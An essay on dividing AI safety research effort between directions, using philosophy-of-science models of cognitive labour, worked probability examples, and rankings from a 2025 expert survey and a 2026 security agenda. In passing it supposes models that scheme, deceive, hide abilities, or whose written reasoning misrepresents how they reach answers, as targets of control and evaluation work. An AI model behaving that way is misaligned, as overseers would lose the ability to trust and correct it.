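The study of conference data concludes that the field should focus on making research better and more relevant, rather than only on adding papers and researchers. That may be good advice, but the study's counts don't establish it, since it didn't measure how good the papers were or whether anyone used them.

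### Can people read only their own part?

Researchers usually deal with a growing literature by specialising. Across all years, the conference data include 657 papers on interpretability, 27 on agent foundations and 9 on control. Conferences publish only part of the work in each direction, and the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 outputs on control from a single year. A specialist in control could still read all 22 carefully in a few weeks, but nobody could read everything on interpretability that carefully.

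If readers specialise, overload starts within the crowded directions. Newcomers to interpretability make it harder for other interpretability researchers to find readers, but they don't take readers from control research. The two directions compete only for the readers they share, such as conference reviewers, grantmakers, people choosing a first project and visitors to the same online forum.

Specialists can also miss useful results from other parts of the field. A method for detecting deception inside a model might improve a system that monitors untrusted models, but only if someone knows about both. The 2025 review covers about 70 research agendas, which form roughly 2,400 possible pairs. In most pairs, the two agendas probably have little to offer each other, but someone has to check to find out.

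Some of the missing connections may lie outside AI safety. *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests systematically searching general AI papers for results that matter to safety even though their authors didn't intend them to. The post notes that the field may not have missed anything, so the first step would be a trial search of a few hundred papers to count the useful results.

Specialisation also makes checking harder. The people who read every paper in a small research direction mostly accept its assumptions already, so an error in those assumptions can survive for years. Dividing a field into smaller subjects doesn't necessarily prevent a few papers from dominating, either. Houssard and colleagues found that citations also became more concentrated in several subjects that averaged only about 2,000 papers a year.

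### Do reviews and new venues help?

A good review saves time because a few people read widely so that others don't have to. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises about 800 links by agenda, with short descriptions and known criticisms. The number of links has grown from about 200 in the 2023 edition and 300 in the 2024 edition, partly because the reviewers have searched harder each year. They spent about two hours on each entry and asked some 60 people to check all or part of the draft.

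They also say that the result is "still too long to read". In *Methodology*, they estimate that the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year and expect compiling the list by hand to eventually stop making sense, even with help from language models. That help has already caused errors. One reader pointed out that three outputs listed for a group had correct links but invented titles, and that the critique listed for the group didn't exist.

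Another reader called the review an amazing resource that helps them understand the field a little better every year. Such comments show some people find it useful, but nobody seems to have measured whether readers discover work they would otherwise have missed. A popular review might concentrate attention further by sending its readers to the same papers. The reviewers try to include early work that is hard to describe, but admit they mostly capture clear work on clear problems.

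Dedicated venues can filter work more thoroughly. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, held the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) in March, the latest in a series. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are leading the launch of a journal for alignment research. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out their plans, argues that workshops filter poorly for quality and that only the most popular online posts receive deep expert review. The founders have an interest in finding fault with existing venues, but their description of online posts resembles the concentration of attention in much larger fields.

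The journal will pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. For each accepted paper, one reviewer will write a public summary of its strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. At most journals, readers learn only that the reviewers let a paper through, so the summary would let thousands of people benefit from a few experts' careful reading. Chu and Evans recommended something similar. They thought it impractical to ask scientists to publish less, so they called for leading journals to direct attention towards new ideas.

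The organisers tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. They were pleased with the summaries and saw little conflict between authors and reviewers. The first reports arrived promptly, but later replies were slow. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers, asked for their opinions of it, or tested whether the summaries helped anyone decide what to read. The journal could test this by initially adding summaries to a random half of its papers and comparing how often people read and build on each half.

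Senior researchers' time is more likely than money to be the main obstacle. The founders consider $3,000 per paper reasonable, so reviewing 1,000 papers a year would cost $3 million, a small part of what donors give to the field. If each paper needed 20 hours of reviewing, the work would take about ten people working full time. Many of those hours would have to come from the senior researchers who are already too busy to supervise newcomers.

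A publication venue also affects which research directions get careful readers. In 2026, *The Alignment Journal* began inviting selected authors to submit, and it plans to accept submissions from everyone in October. Its scope favours theory and other work that will outlast today's models. The editors will normally reject evaluations that offer no conceptual advance, as well as interpretability papers that report what is inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on governance. Agent foundations, which rarely appears at the main conferences, could benefit greatly, but most authors in the crowded parts of interpretability will have to publish elsewhere.

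## How should people be divided when nobody knows which direction will work?

Editors, grantmakers and newcomers have to choose between research directions before anyone knows which will work. Philosophers of science study a simpler version of this choice, in which a community has several ways to approach one problem and has to decide how many people should try each. They call this the division of cognitive labour.

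Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either analyse X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. If X-rays don't work on this molecule, nobody will find its structure, even though no individual chose badly.

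Something similar nearly happened in geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with these stubborn few, even if they were being unreasonable.

In his model, an approach's chance of success depends on n, the number of people working on it. The chance is zero when nobody tries, rises as people join and levels off at a ceiling c, because some approaches would fail however many people tried them. One version is

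p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that two approaches can't both succeed. Out of N people, the best number to put on the approach with the higher ceiling is then

n = N/2 + (ln c₁ − ln c₂)/(2k),

or all N if the formula gives a larger number. A community should therefore divide if it has many people, if extra people help quickly or if the two ceilings are close.

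Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass. In this version, if an approach needs 40 people to reach its ceiling, the first four achieve less than 3 per cent of it and 20 achieve half. A community should divide if it has enough people to bring both approaches to their ceilings, but should put everyone on the better approach if it can't bring even one to its ceiling.

### An example with two approaches

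Suppose approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) if n people work on it, and approach B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−m/20)) if m people do. A's ceiling is 60 per cent and B's is 30 per cent, and 20 people bring either approach to 63 per cent of its ceiling. Unlike in Kitcher's version, the two succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B).

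With ten people, all of them should work on A, which gives a 23.6 per cent chance of success. As A fills up, each further person adds less to it. At the best division, moving one person makes no difference, which happens when

0.42 × e^(−n/20) = 0.12 × e^(−m/20),

or n − m = 20 × ln 3.5, about 25. B is therefore worth staffing only if the field has more than about 25 people, and everyone beyond the first 25 should be split equally between A and B.

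| People | Best division (A and B) | Chance with best division | Chance with everyone on A | Chance with equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 0 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 33 and 7 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 80 | 52 and 28 | 65.6% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| 160 | 93 and 67 | 71.2% | 60.0% | 71.0% |

A larger field has room to work on B, and growth also changes which mistake does the most harm. Dividing people equally lowers the chance of success by 4.6 percentage points in a field of ten, but by only 0.2 points in a field of 160, where putting everyone on A lowers it by 11 points. Fifty-seven people divided well have a better chance than any number working on A alone.

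How much one person's choice matters depends on what everyone else has chosen. If 80 people are working on A and none on B, the next person raises the chance of success by 0.60 points by working on B and by 0.05 points by working on A. If the 80 are split 52 to 28, the next person adds about the same by working on either.

### Approaches that fail together and wrong estimates

AI safety directions often share assumptions, so they may not fail independently. For example, two methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning will both fail if that reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reaches its answers. The next table changes only how A and B are related, keeping their individual chances the same.

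| Relation between A and B | Field size above which B is worth staffing | Best division of 80 people | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one can succeed, as Kitcher assumes | 14 | 47 and 33 | 78.5% |
| They are independent | 25 | 52 and 28 | 65.6% |
| Both rely on an assumption with a 70% chance of being true | 42 | 61 and 19 | 60.5% |
| B can work only if A can too | never | 80 and 0 | 58.9% |

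In the last row, working on B doesn't protect against A failing, because whatever rules out A also rules out B. A field with dozens of directions may therefore be less protected against failure than it seems. Someone who wants to spread the risk should look for directions that would fail for different reasons.

The estimates may also be wrong. Suppose the 80 people have A and B the wrong way round, and B has the 60 per cent ceiling. If they put 52 people on A and 28 on B, their chance of success is 60.4 per cent instead of 65.6. If they all chose A, it is 29.5 per cent. An equal split gives 64.4 per cent whichever approach is better, so it beats 52 to 28 unless they are at least 76 per cent sure which one that is.

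A field of ten researchers needs less confidence to put everyone on one direction. Doing so beats splitting them equally between two if they are at least 61 per cent sure which is better, because ten people can't make much progress on both. Small fields therefore have more reason than large ones to act on an uncertain ranking.

### Can self-interest produce a good division?

Nobody assigns researchers to directions, so even if researchers knew the best division, they would need some way to reach it. Kitcher suggests that ambition might help. If whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful approach is equally likely to win it, some people will leave a crowded approach for a less promising one where they have fewer rivals.

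In the example, if each successful approach pays its own prize, 80 selfish researchers settle at 60 on A and 20 on B. Their chance of success is 65.2 per cent, almost as high as under the best division. They spread out a little late, because the first person moves to B only when the field has 34 people, although the field would benefit from a move at about 25.

Prizes work less well when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. The first person to switch to it would have almost no chance of succeeding alone, so everyone may stay where they are. Kitcher's solution relies on laboratory heads, whose students move with them when they change approach. A funder could do much the same by paying a whole team to start on a neglected direction instead of giving one person a grant.

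Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule helps to divide researchers efficiently, even though it looks unfair. Under this rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit and anyone who comes second gets none, however close they were. Strevens compares it with a scheme that rewards each person for how much they add to their own approach's chance of success.

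In the example, that gentler scheme would divide people 47 to 33. This puts slightly too many on B, because the scheme rewards them for raising B's chance of success even though a second solution adds nothing if A has already worked. The priority rule draws more people to the approach more likely to work, and Strevens considers the resulting division closer to the best one. The choice of scheme matters very little in this example, since the gentler one still gives a 65.4 per cent chance of success.

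Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that these arguments assume every researcher knows how many people are working on each approach and how its chance of success depends on that number. They tested both assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one and were rewarded for their marginal contributions.

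In one set of simulations, the two projects had the same ceiling and payoff, but the hard one needed more people. Muldoon and Weisberg scattered the scientists over a grid and let each see only the choices of those within a certain distance. A scientist needed a range of about 24 units to see everyone. When the range fell to 12, most scientists chose the easy project, and when it fell below 7, nobody worked on the hard one. This happened because scientists who saw only a few colleagues on the easy project thought it still needed help.

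Disagreement about the projects did less damage. In another set, the scientists could see everyone's choices but had different estimates of how easy each project was. Even when the standard deviation of these estimates was as large as one project's true value, only 7 per cent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. This rose to nearly 12 per cent when the projects differed more in difficulty. However, the estimates were right on average, so errors partly cancelled out. They wouldn't if most of a field had learned the same mistaken view from the same teachers.

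AI safety researchers can learn something about one another's choices from headcounts and annual reviews. These sources mostly show how people are divided between directions, but the right division also depends on how many people there are in total. Having 65 per cent of people on A is right for a field of 80 but wrong for a field of ten. The public headcount may miss too many people to show which of these is closer to the field's real size.

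Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a chance of 0.6 could mean for an approach that a community tries only once. Chemists who believed in phlogiston were never going to understand chemical reactions, and scientists who thought DNA carried heredity were right from the start. On this view, the numbers describe how much people would bet, and reasonable people can bet differently. They conclude that the priority rule could make the division of researchers worse. If poorly informed researchers already crowd onto the approach more likely to succeed, the rule may draw in still more of them and leave nobody on the other.

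Credit also doesn't always go to whoever was first. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that researchers usually credit the person they first hear about. Thomas Schelling is famous for a simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, although James Sakoda had published a more general version shortly before. A little-known researcher has less reason to risk several years on a neglected approach, because someone better connected may get the credit if it works.

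Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, which is a further difficulty for safety research. A company may say it has found a method that stops its models from deceiving people, and years may pass before anyone discovers that the method only hides the deception. Someone has to check such claims, but Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating earlier work. A field that relied on prizes alone might produce solutions well but struggle to find out which of them work.

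### What experts said in 2025

Applying the model would require estimates of the ceiling and speed of progress for every direction in AI safety. The nearest substitute may be *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20 broad ones and rated areas within them.

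Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

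| Rank | Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
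| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 59 | Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
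| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis, a part of interpretability | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The exact order at the top means very little. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third. A 3 would have put it sixth. The sixth-place area's score is much more reliable because it is based on 16 ratings.

The survey collected only 546 assessments, about five per area, and O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question. The omitted areas included every one under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so the survey can't show how experts would rank that work against evaluations. It also doesn't include a score for evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research.

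Different people rated different areas, so an area could also rank highly because its raters were generous. Specialists may favour their own subject, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous. But some respondents were willing to give low scores to areas they knew. Research on why neural networks train as they do came last, with a promise score of 4.67 from three specialists.

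The high ranking of evaluation work is more believable than the exact order of the areas. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the areas on which respondents agreed most were also about evaluation, monitoring or detection. But the question about tractability favours work that shows results within two years, which is common for evaluations and rare for theory. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different period or budget would have changed the ranking.

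Security work shows how much the budget matters. Controlling access to models and closing weak points in the systems around them scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which placed this work 44th. A government with $500 million to spend might reasonably rank it near the top.

The averages also hide disagreement. Twelve people rated the importance of work on AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. The average was 3.92 on a five-point scale, but the variance was 2.63, which is very high for that scale, so some raters must have thought the work extremely important while others saw little value in it. To judge such an area, we need to know which group is right, and the average doesn't show that.

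### How the 2026 security agenda chose its priorities

AI security overlaps with AI safety and includes protecting models from theft, preventing their use in cyberattacks and restraining harmful AI agents. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked projects in this area more elaborately. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of about 60 projects, which 14 experts extended and scored for importance at a workshop. Seven others then scored how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed. The formula for cost-effectiveness was

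average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The formula partly accounts for diminishing returns, since a project that three groups already pursue gets a quarter of the score it would get if nobody pursued it. How large this reduction should be depends on how hard the project is. If each group has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a fourth group adds 73 per cent as much to the overall chance of success as the first did. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the fourth adds only 12.5 per cent as much. The formula therefore undervalues crowded projects that are very hard and overvalues crowded ones that are easy.

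The importance scores also need care, because they give a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. A project that all 14 experts rate 4 averages 10, while a project that two experts rate 5 and the other twelve rate 2 averages 14.3 and ranks higher. This makes sense if the best projects are ten times as important as good ones.

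Only two projects ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, while an online collection of trusted tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. A government department might reasonably start with the strategy and a small charity with the collection.

Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security, and helped design the process. Standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The agenda discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND, a research organisation which employs several other authors, asked independent reviewers to check the method for bias. That was a sensible precaution, but the review can't show what a different group of experts would have chosen.

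The agenda and the 2025 survey both rate confidential computing, which protects models and data while a computer is using them, as important, but neither puts it among the best uses of limited effort. They seem to disagree about mathematical proofs of security and safety, which came ninth for importance in the agenda and 54th for promise in the survey. This may not be a real contradiction, because their questions differed slightly.

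### The case for ranking

If time is short, a field can't wait for better estimates. Suppose the 80 people in the example have half as long and each achieves half as much. A should then have 50 more people than B instead of 25, which puts 65 people on A and 15 on B. With a quarter of the time, everyone should work on A. A field that expects dangerous systems within a few years therefore has more reason to concentrate on its best bets, even if it isn't very sure which those are.

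Kitcher's model of rival theories, exactly one of which is true, gives a similar result. If everyone backs the likelier theory, the community gains a value u₁ when it is right and loses u₁ when it is wrong. If people divide, they gain a smaller value u₂ when the evidence settles the question, which happens with probability p. Dividing is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true. If u₂ is half of u₁ and p is 0.5, this holds when the theories' chances differ by less than 25 percentage points. If a deadline reduces p to 0.2, they have to differ by less than 10. A deadline would probably also reduce what a united community could achieve, so this somewhat exaggerates the case for concentrating.

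Directions can also depend on one another. A method of controlling a dangerous model may be useless unless someone else's evaluation shows which models are dangerous. Suppose that A and B both have to succeed. The best division of 80 people is then 40 and 40, even though A has twice the ceiling, and the chance that both succeed is 13.5 per cent. If 75 people choose A because it is more popular, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. Even if each of them has a good reason for working on A, the field still needs somebody to notice that B is short of people.

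When nobody compares research directions, people tend to follow each other. Newcomers often choose interpretability because their teachers work on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that newcomers crowd into the most visible laboratories and the topics currently in fashion. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes an earlier model by Brock and Durlauf in which a theory becomes more attractive as more scientists adopt it. A community can then settle on a worse theory and stay with it even when evidence for a better one appears.

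But a published ranking could cause the same problem if every newcomer picked the top area, just as the chemists all used X-rays. Estimates of how many more people each direction could usefully take would be better, provided someone updated them as people moved.

### The case for breadth

The surveys are too weak to justify abandoning a direction. In the example, if the ranking of directions is wrong, a field that divided its people loses about 5 percentage points, while one that put everyone on the apparent favourite loses 36. The 2025 survey might be reason enough to fund more evaluations, but it would be a mistake to close down agent foundations because 11 people gave one part of it middling scores.

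Breadth also lets people learn which directions work. If the 80 people in the example could find out at the start which approaches could succeed, they could all join one of those, and their chance of success would rise from 65.6 to 70.7 per cent. But usually somebody has to work on an approach to find out. Weisberg's project description, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, compares research to a landscape that scientists must explore to find the high ground. This argument is strongest for directions where people can tell early whether the work is failing, which is often impossible with theories of future systems.

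Any ranking also leaves out directions that nobody has thought of yet. Respondents to the 2025 survey suggested 16 that weren't among the 105 areas. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* points out that the people who invent new approaches come from the same workforce as those who develop existing ones, so a field that assigns everyone to the approaches it currently favours will stop producing alternatives.

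Finally, people differ in what they do well. A review, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, finds that many of the benefits of dividing research come from these differences. With 60 people on A and 20 on B, the next person does about twice as much good on B if they would be equally productive on either. Someone more than twice as productive on A should still choose A. The closer a field is to its best division, the more a newcomer should rely on personal fit. This is also a reason not to press established specialists to change direction, since switching sets them back, as the dispute over interpretability showed.

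Personal fit is a much weaker argument for funders, who can choose whom to hire and train. According to *Resource Allocation across Fields* (Ottaviani, 2019), funders usually either fix each field's budget in advance, as America's National Science Foundation does, or divide money between fields in proportion to applications, as the European Research Council does. If AI safety funders divided money in proportion to applications, the most popular directions would get the most, whatever their prospects. Fixed budgets could protect a neglected direction for several years while people found out whether it worked, but someone would have to decide the size of each budget.
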